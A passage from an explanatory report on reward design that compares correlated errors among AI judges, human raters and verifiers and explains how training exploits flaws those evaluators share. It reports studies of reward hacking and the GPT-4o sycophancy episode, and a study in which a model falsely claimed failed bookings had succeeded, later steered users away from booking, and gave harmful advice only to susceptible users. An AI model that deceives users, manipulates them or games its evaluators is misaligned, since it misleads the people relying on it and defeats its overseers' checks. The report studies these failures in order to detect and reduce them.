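The models in these two studies date from early 2025 or before. Chen tested a newer pool, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and measured how often all the models failed at once. On competition maths, Chen estimates that this happened about 2.5 times as often as the correlations between models predicted (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). A more detailed statistical model that used each pair's correlation separately raised the predicted rate only from 2.1% to 2.3%.

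The same pattern appeared in other tests, again on a small number of problems. All 67 models failed on 13 of 298 harder maths problems, and all 18 models in a programming test failed on 5 of 63 tasks. But of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, there were none that all 52 models got wrong.

Chen asked 79 of the science questions again without the answer options. In the multiple-choice version, at least one model had answered each question correctly. Without the options, every model failed the same 10 questions (12.7%, interval 6.2% to 22.0%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Five AI judges graded the written answers, so errors the judges share could have affected the count of 10.

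Guessing explains much of the difference. If 52 models know nothing about a four-option question and guess independently, the chance that all are wrong is less than one in a million. The all-wrong rate would look reassuringly low even though no model knew the answer. Lucky guesses are even more likely with pass-or-fail verdicts. A low all-wrong rate among judges therefore does not show that any of them can recognise the error.

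### What variety still buys

Panels can still help. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, compared a panel of smaller models from separate families with a single large judge on six datasets. The panel performed better, showed less bias towards its members' own families and cost less than a seventh as much. Kohli reads this as a comparison with an average judge, which a panel can beat by diluting individual quirks. On that reading, a panel could get this result without beating its best member.

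Models from different families err somewhat more independently than models from the same family. In Chen's tests with 15 models, the average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mix of easier benchmarks, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one. Kohli found a difference of about 0.05 on MNLI and 0.11 on RewardBench. However, each of the three most correlated pairs on MNLI combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93. Seven judges with the original average correlation would have had an effective number of 2.09, so choosing the best judges made their errors more alike.

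Choosing judges by how their errors overlap works better than choosing them by model family or accuracy alone. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* describes a search that started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them. The best swaps raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of its diversity by 25% to 56%. The removed judges ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The search chose and scored panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new items.

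### Detecting errors that a panel shares

For *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin took true claims from a fact-checking dataset and falsified some by changing a number and others by replacing a name. Three small AI judges from different families accepted or rejected each claim without consulting evidence. Because the researchers planted the errors, the test does not depend on a human majority for the correct answers.

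| | Changed numbers | Changed names |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that the majority accepted | 42.7% | 11.9% |
| False claims that all three judges accepted | 20.1% | 3.5% |
| Share of majority errors with a split vote | 53% | 71% |

This is close to a direct test of whether disagreement exposes errors. Checking every split vote against trusted evidence removed the errors in the last row but left every unanimous error. Among claims that a stronger model could recognise as false, unanimous acceptance was about 3 times as common for numbers, and 18 times as common for names, as it would be if the judges' errors were independent.

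A comparison of panels on 190 false scientific claims fits the trend that Goel and colleagues found. Three small judges wrongly accepted 40 of the claims by majority vote, including 10 unanimously. Three much larger judges accepted 44, including 21 unanimously. Checking for split votes would therefore have caught 75% of the small panel's errors but only 52% of the large panel's.

Zhou and Lin propose testing a panel of AI judges for shared errors before relying on it. A developer gives the panel a set of claims known to be false and flags it if three conditions hold: the average correlation between the judges' missed errors exceeds 0.15, unanimous misses are more than 1.5 times as common as they would be if the judges erred independently, and the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. Once a panel is flagged, the same judges review every claim it accepts by majority again, this time with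 trusted evidence.

When false claims contained changed numbers or changed names, this method removed all false acceptances and used at most about half as many evidence-based checks as checking every claim. But it accepted only 58% to 64% of the true claims, compared with all of them when every claim was checked, because the panel's rejections were final. The gain comes from the evidence, and the measurement only determines whether to use it. A panel that passes the test can also become unreliable when the type of error changes. One panel passed on claims that contradict themselves, but accepted 42.9% of the claims with false numbers that replaced them.

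CARE, the statistical model that did no better than a plain mean in Afrin and Shihab's small test, is meant instead to subtract the error that judges share. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model reduced error by up to 26.8% across 12 public benchmarks. By default, the model assumes that the strongest influence the judges share is quality. If that seems doubtful, researchers can use a small set of human ratings to identify quality instead.

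For continuous scores, the guarantee also requires quality and the other influences to affect the judges in sufficiently different patterns. Suppose higher quality raises four judges' scores equally, a pattern of (1, 1, 1, 1), while length raises two judges' scores and lowers the other two, a pattern of (1, 1, −1, −1). The products of the matching entries sum to zero, as the guarantee requires, so CARE can separate the two influences. If length raises all four scores equally, the patterns are identical and CARE cannot separate them. In the separable case, the judges would have disagreed about long answers anyway. If training has made outputs differ more in their power to sway judges than in quality, the default rule will wrongly treat that power as quality.

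### Whether people and AI judges share weaknesses

AI judges and human raters may respond to the same features, because AI judges learn from human text and developers often train them further on human preferences. The two may therefore make some of the same mistakes, even when a developer pairs them in the hope that they won't.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI judges share the biases of human raters. Goel and colleagues note that AI judges tend to favour long answers and options in certain positions, and that studies have sometimes found the same biases in people. The raters studied by Eisenstein and colleagues slightly preferred longer summaries, and reward models trained on their choices strongly preferred them. Yet in an experiment by Bukharin and colleagues, people recognised most of the attacks on reward models, including many that one AI judge missed. Kohli found another difference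 between AI judges and people. On the MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the mistakes were wrongly choosing "contradiction", although the human majority chose that label on only 16.5% of all items. The judges also disagreed only slightly more on items that divided people, with a rank correlation of 0.30.

Kohli estimates that people are more independent of one another than AI judges are. Ten people would count as 5.8 independent votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. By the effective-number formula, these figures imply that two people's errors correlate at 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for the AI judges.

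However, the method favours human raters. Kohli drew ten labels at random from each item's 100, rather than following ten actual raters, and treated the majority label among the 100 as correct. If a misleading sentence fools 80 people, their answer counts as correct and the 20 who saw through it are marked wrong.

For items with two options, we can calculate how much this matters. Let d be the share of people who dissent from the majority on an item, and let D be its average over all items. Two randomly drawn people err independently once the item is fixed, so the correlation between their errors is

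Var(d) / (D(1 − D)).

The share of human raters who dissent, d, is never more than half, so d² is at most d/2 and Var(d) is at most D(1/2 − D), where D is the mean of d. The correlation between human raters therefore cannot exceed (1/2 − D)/(1 − D), which is always below 0.5, while the correlation between two AI judges measured against the same labels can reach 1. People may well be more independent of one another than AI judges are, but we can't tell from these numbers by how much.

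*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* also uses the full set of human labels to estimate how many randomly chosen people would reproduce the opinions of all 100 as accurately as the 32 judges do. The estimates are 2.3 people for MNLI, 3.8 for SNLI and 3.4 for AlphaNLI. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raises them only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A developer who wants to know how people would divide on such an item could learn about as much from asking four people as from using the judges.

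Cross-checking AI judges against people is less useful the more often both are wrong about the same output. Measuring how often that happens requires a standard of correctness that neither group sets. Studies that test separately how easily each group is swayed cannot measure this overlap. Researchers would have to show both groups the same answers, varying only the length, confidence or flattery, and record which ones fool both.

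## Combining human, AI and verifier signals in one reward

AI judges from different companies still make many of the same mistakes, so developers who want more independence can combine sources that work in different ways. For example, a test suite runs the code, a rater reads the explanation, and a reward model predicts which answer people would prefer. But these sources measure different things, so they often disagree even when the policy has swayed none of them.

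### What different sources measure

*R2E-Gym* (2025) compares two ways of evaluating a coding agent's repairs. Tests show directly whether the code works, but a good repair and a bad one may pass the same tests. A model that reads the agent's work can give finer scores, but those scores may depend more on the agent's stated reasoning than on the code. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, the success rate levelled off at about 43% when either method alone was used to choose among many attempts. The researchers combined the methods by taking the attempts that the model ranked highest, comparing their test results and using the model's score to break ties. This raised the success rate to 51% with 26 attempts per problem. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) also reports that generated tests and AI-written grading criteria can work better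 together than either does alone.

Running two kinds of check on every attempt takes a lot of compute, though *LatentSift* (2026) reports using 49% to 62% fewer tokens for verification while matching or beating an existing combined method.

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of a verifier and a reward model. They collected 750 answers to 250 maths problems that are hard to check automatically. The best rule-based verifier accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. A reward model with a low cut-off accepted 91.7% of the correct answers, but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

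These figures imply that about 52% of the answers were correct and that the two sources disagreed on 34% to 43% of all answers. Between a third and a half of those disagreements were over correct answers, most of which the checker had rejected. The developer's choice of cut-off also affects which answers the sources disagree on. Raising it from 1 to 7 on the reward model's scale lowered the share of wrong answers accepted to 18.1% and the share of correct answers accepted to 62.4%, so some disagreements would disappear and others would arise even if the answers stayed the same.

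Scores are easier to compare if they are *calibrated*, meaning that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of being correct. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models that were almost equally good at picking the best of several coding attempts. One was about three times better calibrated and also better at separating successes from failures overall. An agent trained on its scores improved steadily, while training on the other model's scores became unstable and collapsed.

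Developers can correct a pass-or-fail judge by measuring its mistakes on labelled examples. Let f be the share of failures that the judge passes and m the share of successes that it fails. The corrected reward is

(verdict − f)/(1 − f − m),

where the verdict is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With f = 0.1 and m = 0.3, a pass becomes 1.5 and a fail becomes −0.17. The average reward is then 1 for successes and 0 for failures, as it would be with a perfect judge.

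Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, used this correction to train agents that operate a computer through its screen. They trained a separate agent for each of three operating systems, and average success rose from 23% before training to 31% with the judge's raw verdicts and 36% with corrected ones. However, with one judge and fixed error rates, the correction only shifts and stretches the rewards, so it cannot change which outputs score higher. The extra gain probably came from how the training algorithm responds to the size of the rewards. The correction has a clearer purpose in a mixture, where it puts judges with different error rates on the same scale. It still fails against sway, because training can raise f after the developer has measured it. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that an improving agent may change the judge's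 error rates.

### Five rules applied to three sources

Suppose a rater, an AI judge and a verifier score outputs from 0 to 1 on comparable scales. An honest output scores 0.55, 0.60 and 0.50. A second output sways the rater and scores 0.95, 0.50 and 0.40. A third sways both the rater and the judge and scores 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10.

| Rule | Honest output | Sways the rater | Sways the rater and the judge |
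|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Median | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Mean, but zero if the verifier gives less than 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0 |

The mean gives both of the bad outputs a higher score than the honest one. The median scores the output that sways one source below the honest one, but scores the output that sways two far above it, because two of three sources form a majority. The minimum scores both bad outputs below the honest one, and so does a sufficiently large penalty for disagreement.

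The verifier's veto rejects the third output but not the second, which scores just high enough to avoid it. A median combined with the veto would reject both. A developer could also keep the mean and give the verifier more weight, dividing the rest equally between the rater and the judge. The verifier's weight would then have to exceed 41% to reject the third output and 60% to reject the second.

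Suppose a fourth output is an excellent answer. The rater scores it at 0.90 and the judge at 0.80, but the verifier gives it 0.10 because the policy didn't put the final result in the required box. The output that swayed two sources got the same three scores, so every rule that rejects that output also rejects the excellent one.

Taking the minimum gives a good answer a low score if even one source misreads it, which happens more often as sources are added. If each source independently misreads 5% of good answers, the minimum gives a low score to 14% of good answers with three sources and to 40% with ten. A strict veto can reject even more. On the hard-to-check problems that Tao and colleagues collected, a veto by the best checker would have rejected 32% of the correct answers, and a veto by the strictest checker would have rejected 90%.

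Vetoes make more sense for specific violations that a checker can recognise reliably. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describe training systems that give no reward to an answer with fabricated citations. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) instead penalises a model, for example for giving its answer before the reasoning or writing the reasoning outside the required tags. Vetoes and penalties also depend on the checker's accuracy, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that policies learn to exploit verifiers that accept too much.

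### How often a disagreement means sway

A developer could send every disagreement to an expert instead of changing the reward. Whether this is practical depends on how many disagreements have causes other than the AI system swaying an evaluator.

Suppose that 1% of outputs sway a source, and that the sources disagree on 90% of those outputs and on 25% of the rest. Among 10,000 outputs, 100 sway a source, and the sources disagree on 90 of them. They also disagree on 2,475 of the other 9,900. So only 90 of the 2,565 disagreements, or 3.5%, involve a swayed source.

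Disagreement still helps somewhat. An expert who reviewed the 2,565 outputs on which sources disagree would find 90 that sway a source, compared with about 26 expected in a random sample of the same size. Sway is also rarer than average among the outputs on which all sources agree, occurring in only 10 of 7,435. But a developer who treated every disagreement as proof of sway would be wrong more than 96% of the time.

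The same calculation in terms of odds shows what would make a disagreement more informative:

odds of sway after a disagreement = odds before × (disagreement rate with sway ÷ disagreement rate without it).

In the example, this is 1/99 × 0.90/0.25, or about 1 to 27. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Share of flagged disagreements that involve sway |
|---|---|
| Original example | 3.5% |
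| Sources disagree on every output that sways one of them | 3.9% |
| Sources disagree on only 5% of the other outputs | 15.4% |
| 10% of outputs sway a source | 28.6% |
| Only large disagreements count: 60% of outputs with sway, 2% of the rest | 23.3% |

Making the sources better at exposing sway hardly changes the result, because they already expose 90% of the sway. Reducing disagreement that has other causes matters much more. Developers can do this by fixing parsing errors, giving every source the same instructions and calibrating the scores. They can also set a higher threshold for disagreement, although in the last row this misses 40 of the 100 outputs that sway a source.

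The direction of the disagreement also helps. A developer who is concerned that persuasive writing has swayed the rater can ignore cases in which the verifier gave the higher score. If half of the innocent disagreements are of that type, ignoring them raises the share that involves sway from 3.5% to 6.8%. Adding a second check with the same two disagreement rates would instead raise the share from 3.5% to 11.6%, provided its innocent disagreements were unrelated to those of the first.

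Sway is easier to detect as it becomes more common. If the share of outputs that sway a source rose from 1% to 10%, the overall disagreement rate would rise from about 26% to 31.5%. With a sample of 10,000 outputs, the developer could measure this rate to within about one percentage point, so the increase would be obvious even though sway still wouldn't cause most disagreements. The developer would still have to rule out other causes of the increase, such as harder prompts. A rise from no sway to 1% would add only 0.65 points and could easily go unnoticed.

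### How developers build mixed rewards

Many training systems use several kinds of feedback source but never compare them. In *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), a verifier scores answers to prompts that a program can check, and a reward model scores the rest. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes a similar division, and *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a system that draws on rules, human feedback and AI feedback. Dividing prompts gives each task a suitable source. But if only one source scores an answer, no other source can disagree with it when it is wrong.

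When a reward is the sum of scores from several sources, those sources all score the same answer. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) adds two checkers to a reward model trained on human preferences. One compares the factual claims in two answers, gathers evidence about the differences and scores each answer. The other finds explicit requirements in the prompt, such as a word limit, and writes and runs a program to test whether the answer meets them. A language model selects the checkers each prompt needs, and the system adds their scores to the reward model's with equal weight.

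On three sets of answer pairs, the combined system picked the better answer 72.5% of the time on average, compared with 56.5% for the reward model alone. To test whether the gain came simply from adding another model, Peng and colleagues removed the checking procedures and asked the same language model to score each answer directly. Accuracy on the three sets fell from 73.1%, 68.2% and 75.5% to 55.4%, 58.8% and 58.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from the checking procedures.

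This worked better with some models than others. In a version built on a weaker language model, accuracy on one of the three sets was 52.9% with the checkers and 55.5% without them. The factual checker also relied by default on knowledge stored in its language model, so it could repeat that model's errors. Giving it a search engine lowered the overall result to 70.3%, possibly because some search results were irrelevant.

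The checkers helped in training too. Peng and colleagues had a model generate several answers to each prompt, then trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. When the preference model alone chose these pairs, accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 54.8% to 51.6%. When the combined system (again the weaker version) chose them, accuracy was 55.3%. The preference model had rewarded something that made answers less accurate, and adding the checkers prevented the loss.

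A *gate* gives one source priority. Tao and colleagues first use a verifier to divide the answers to a question into accepted and rejected groups. Within each group, they rescale the reward model's scores to a number z, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The reward is then

−α + 2αz for a rejected answer, and
1 − β + 2βz for an accepted one.

For problems that are easy to check, they set α and β to 0.05. Rejected answers then earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. If the checker works, the page that ends in the wrong answer, 14, earns less than a clumsy answer that correctly gives 4, no matter how persuasive the page is.

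They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems that are easy to check. The next table gives its average accuracy on four tests with easily checked answers and its accuracy on HardVerify-Math, the set of 250 problems that are harder to check.

| Source of the reward | Four easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Verifier alone | 58.3% | 61.0% |
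| Best of three weighted sums | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Gate | 60.8% | 69.4% |
| Gate, with more weight on questions where reward-model scores vary | 62.0% | 73.2% |

The weighted sums were hardly better than the verifier alone, perhaps because the two scores were on different scales. In one training run, the reward model's average score rose from below 5 to above 40, while the verifier gives only 0 or 1. If the sums used raw scores, then even with 90% of the weight on the verifier, a pass would add only 0.9 points, while scoring ten points higher on the reward model would add 1. The nominal weights would then be a poor guide to which source had more influence. Replacing the reward model with one about ten times larger did not consistently improve the gated method, so how the scores were combined seems to have mattered more than the reward model's size.

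Training on problems that are hard to check shows the weakness of each source. Training with the verifier alone lowered accuracy on the four easily checked tests from 48.2% to 47.4%, while the reward model alone raised it to 55.1% and the gated method raised it to 56.8%. But in a separate analysis of reward-model training, the score on hard-to-check problems kept rising while accuracy on a standard maths test fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step 150. The researchers selected the hard-to-check problems because generated solutions had failed the checker, so some may have been hard to solve rather than hard to check.

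### Where one source still decides alone

When the verifier rejects every answer to a question, the reward model still determines which wrong answer scores highest, even with the gate. Standard versions of the training algorithm rescale rewards among answers to the same question, so even a difference of 0.1 can have as much effect as a larger one. *VeriGate* (2026) explicitly falls back on a model that scores individual reasoning steps, but only when the verifier has rejected all the sampled answers. This lets the policy learn from questions that would otherwise provide no feedback, but it also gives the learned score the most influence on questions where the verifier does not distinguish between the answers.

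Shum and colleagues combine their sources more loosely. Their reward model gives each coding attempt a score between 0 and 1. The system adds 1 to that score if the attempt passes the tests, subtracts 0.5 if the agent doesn't finish, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A failed attempt that the reward model scores at 1 therefore earns as much as a successful attempt that it scores at 0.

An agent trained this way solved 54.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone. The difference is only 15 problems, but the combined reward also came first on four other coding benchmarks. On those, the reward model alone did about as well as the tests alone. A poorly calibrated reward model did much worse, scoring 15.0% on one benchmark where the combined reward scored 32.5%.

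Sources of different kinds can still share errors if one learned from the other. Shum and colleagues labelled their reward model's training examples by running tests. They note that the tests available for real software problems are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the problem. If the tests accept a certain type of bad repair, the reward model may learn to favour it, and the two sources will then agree on the same error. Tao and colleagues likewise say that most reward models for maths learn from problems whose answers a program can check. A developer would need to find out where each source got its labels before counting the two as independent.

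### User reactions as an added reward

Developers can learn a lot from user feedback about what people like, which may differ from what helps them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this with Meta's chatbot in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users could attach a heart to a reply, and did so for about 0.1% of replies. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and added it to existing reward models for helpfulness and safety. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and tried three weights for hearts, testing each resulting model on at least a million live prompts.

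| Weight on hearts | Helpfulness as a share of total weight | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 64% | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 54% | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Adding the new signal reduced helpfulness's share of the total, even though its own weight was not lowered. The models became more cheerful, and both versions trained on hearts asked only about half as many follow-up questions. With the highest weight on hearts, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye in the middle of a conversation. Users often give a heart at the end of a chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model had learned this association, so training reinforced saying goodbye.

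The conflict was visible in the averages, as hearts rose and helpfulness fell. But each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts during training, so the helpfulness model did not score the goodbyes that the heart model rewarded. Han and colleagues suggest a gate as a possible remedy, which would count the predicted hearts only if the same reply also scored high on helpfulness.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

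OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

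The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

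This can happen without any source becoming less accurate. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the user-feedback signal scores the flattering reply 0.6 points higher. In a weighted mean of the two, the flattering reply scores higher once user feedback has more than a third of the weight. The signals disagree by the same amount whatever the weights, but the policy receives only the combined reward.

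OpenAI's evidence for this explanation is limited. The company called it an early assessment and did not publish the weights or a comparison with the new signal removed. Meta's experiment supports the general mechanism, because it varied only the weight of the user signal, but it cannot show how much that signal contributed to OpenAI's problem.

Releasing the update was a separate failure. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It prioritised the favourable results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

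Some of those favourable results were not independent of the training. OpenAI says its user trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the reward. If agreeable replies won better ratings in training, they would probably do so in the trial too. The expert testers were closer to a held-out source, and they disagreed with the other evidence. So better weights might have prevented the behaviour, but more attention to the testers might have stopped the release even with the existing weights.

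The testers' warning is easier to recognise in hindsight. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases when qualitative evidence points to behavioural problems, even if user trials look good. The number of good updates this will delay depends on how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, and neither of OpenAI's accounts includes that figure.

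## What training does to a check that it optimizes against

Premise 5 of the cross-check argument is that the check still works once training responds to it. This premise is hardest to defend when developers build the check into the reward, because the policy then gets more reward for exploiting a flaw that all the sources share than for exploiting a flaw in only one.

### Which flaws pay

If the reward is the mean of J sources' scores, a flaw that adds a point to one source's score without improving the output adds only 1/J to the reward. If the reward is the minimum score, the flaw adds nothing once another source gives the lowest score. A flaw that all J sources share adds the full point under either rule. Combining sources therefore reduces the reward from exploiting source-specific flaws but not shared ones.

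We can estimate the effect on the outputs using the drift penalty from Coste and colleagues. With penalty weight β, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a number proportional to exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward before the penalty. An extra point of reward therefore multiplies an answer's odds by F = exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Suppose that for every 1,000 ordinary answers, the starting policy writes 10 that exploit a flaw in one of four sources and 0.01 that exploit a flaw shared by all four. Each flaw is worth one point, and the sources otherwise score every answer the same. The table shows the number of exploiting answers per 1,000 ordinary ones as training pressure grows.

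| Odds factor F | One-source flaw, only that source in the reward | One-source flaw, mean of four | One-source flaw, minimum of four | Shared flaw, any of these rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 316 | 10 | 10,000 |

Averaging greatly slows the spread of the one-source flaw. The shared flaw starts out a thousand times rarer, but it has caught up by F = 10,000 and dominates after that. An alarm based on disagreement would respond to the one-source flaw and miss the shared one. Repairing the flaws that sources disagree about, as Bukharin and colleagues did, also shifts the mix toward shared flaws.

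### A filter that changed the behaviour

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a small, early example of this in a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant's booking tool failed, which the user could not see. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users rated that reply higher than an admission of failure.

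The researchers then added an AI judge, which removed conversations it considered harmful from the training data. The false claims stopped, but the assistant learned to steer users away from making the booking. That behaviour satisfied both the user and the judge, and it is harder to detect than the false claims.

Williams and colleagues tried four versions of the filter. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In simulated therapy sessions and political conversations, the judge recognised and removed most of the harmful replies, yet the policy still learned to produce such replies from borderline conversations that the judge let through.

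The policy could also single out particular users. In the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users likely to reward harmful advice. The policy learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation, gave them harmful advice and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. A developer who compares average scores could easily miss this, since a random sample of 500 conversations would include only about 10 of these users.

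A policy usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so, as Williams and colleagues point out, it can learn only forms of manipulation that work on average across annotators. Anonymity therefore prevents the policy from targeting individual annotators but, like averaging, doesn't remove the weaknesses that annotators share.

The experiment had no real users, and its models are now old. Five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI withdrew the GPT‑4o update, whose reward included real users' ratings. That episode supports the general concern about user feedback, but it cannot show whether the model had learned to single out particular people.

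### Whether shared flaws take longer to find

One reply to the selection argument is that shared flaws may be rarer and harder for a policy to find. A policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it happens to write an answer that does so. If one answer in 100,000 exploits a shared flaw, a run that samples 50,000 answers has a 39% chance of producing at least one. A delay in exploiting the flaw would give developers time to find it and correct the reward.

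Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured such delays by planting flaws in the reward. The reward was one AI judge's quality score plus 0.5 points if a second judge detected a planted feature. The four features were certain words, a tone of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers tested each feature on an instruction-following dataset and a medical one. They dated the start of hacking to the step when the feature had become common among high-scoring answers and the reward had clearly diverged from the quality score.

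Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues suggest the policy never exploited the other two flaws because the features were rare in those datasets. In the six runs, the delay varied with how closely the feature was associated with good work. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

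| Dataset | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |

Training may reinforce a feature along with the good answers that contain it. If so, the reply is weakest for flaws that look like good work, and some shared flaws do. For example, the lists that became more common in the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues had an odds ratio near 1 in the preference data and were not rare there. However, the pattern in the table comes from only six runs with one small policy, and the researchers did not vary the odds ratio independently.

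Averaging may also delay hacking less than one would expect from how much it shrinks the bonus. When Wang and colleagues varied the bonus from 0.3 to 1 point, a larger bonus could make hacking start earlier, but the flaw then spread at almost the same speed. For example, the planted format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence whatever the bonus. One possible reason is that the training algorithm rescales rewards among answers to the same question, which partly cancels differences in the size of the bonus.

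A direct test would train policies on one, two, four and eight sources, let each policy drift equally far from its starting point, and have experts review samples during training. If the selection argument is right, the share of overrated answers on which all the sources agree should rise with the number of sources. If the reply is right, those answers should also take longer to become common, giving developers enough time to find and repair the flaw. Both could be right, and the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues and by Rentschler and Roberts are consistent with this, because combining sources delayed or softened the decline but left some flaws that most sources rewarded. However, neither experiment counted how many of the remaining errors were unanimous.

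### Keeping a source out of the reward

A flaw in a held-out source earns the policy nothing unless the training sources share it. We can estimate how much this helps with the same drift penalty. If scores and errors are normally distributed, training shifts the average of any quantity by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Suppose the errors have variance σ², any two sources' errors correlate at ρ, and errors are unrelated to quality. Then:

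- the error in the mean training score grows by σ²(1/J + ((J − 1)/J)ρ)/β
- the error in a held-out source's score grows by ρσ²/β
- the gap between the two scores grows by σ²(1 − ρ)/(Jβ).

The developer sees only the gap. The table sets σ²/β to 1.

| Correlation ρ | Sources in the reward | Error in the training score | Error in the held-out score | Visible gap | Share of training error that stays hidden |
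|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.65 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 65% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 88% |

Adding sources to the reward reduces the error but hides a larger share of the error that remains. At a correlation of 0.65, going from one source to four cuts the visible gap by three quarters but the actual error by only about a quarter. A developer who judged the improvement by the gap would greatly overestimate it. In this model, holding out one source that shares few errors with the others is also better than holding out several that resemble them.

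*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a practical version of this check. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers, and the researchers track whether the gap between their scores grows. If one judge is always stricter by the same amount, that difference doesn't change the gap over time, so it can neither cause a false alarm nor hide a growing gap. The check misses an error that grows equally in both judges, because the gap stays the same.

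### One judge in training and three held out

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used three held-out judges to separate two causes of reward hacking. They trained a policy on medical and scientific questions, each with its own *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. One AI judge decided which criteria each answer met, and the weighted result was the reward. The held-out judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers by the same rubrics, but their grades did not affect training.

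The training judge can be wrong about whether an answer meets a criterion. To measure this, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were ones that all three held-out judges rejected. The rubric can also be a poor guide to quality. To test this, the researchers asked the three held-out judges to compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it. The table compares a weak and a strong training judge, with changes in quality given on a seven-point scale.

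| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| New credits that all three rejected, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
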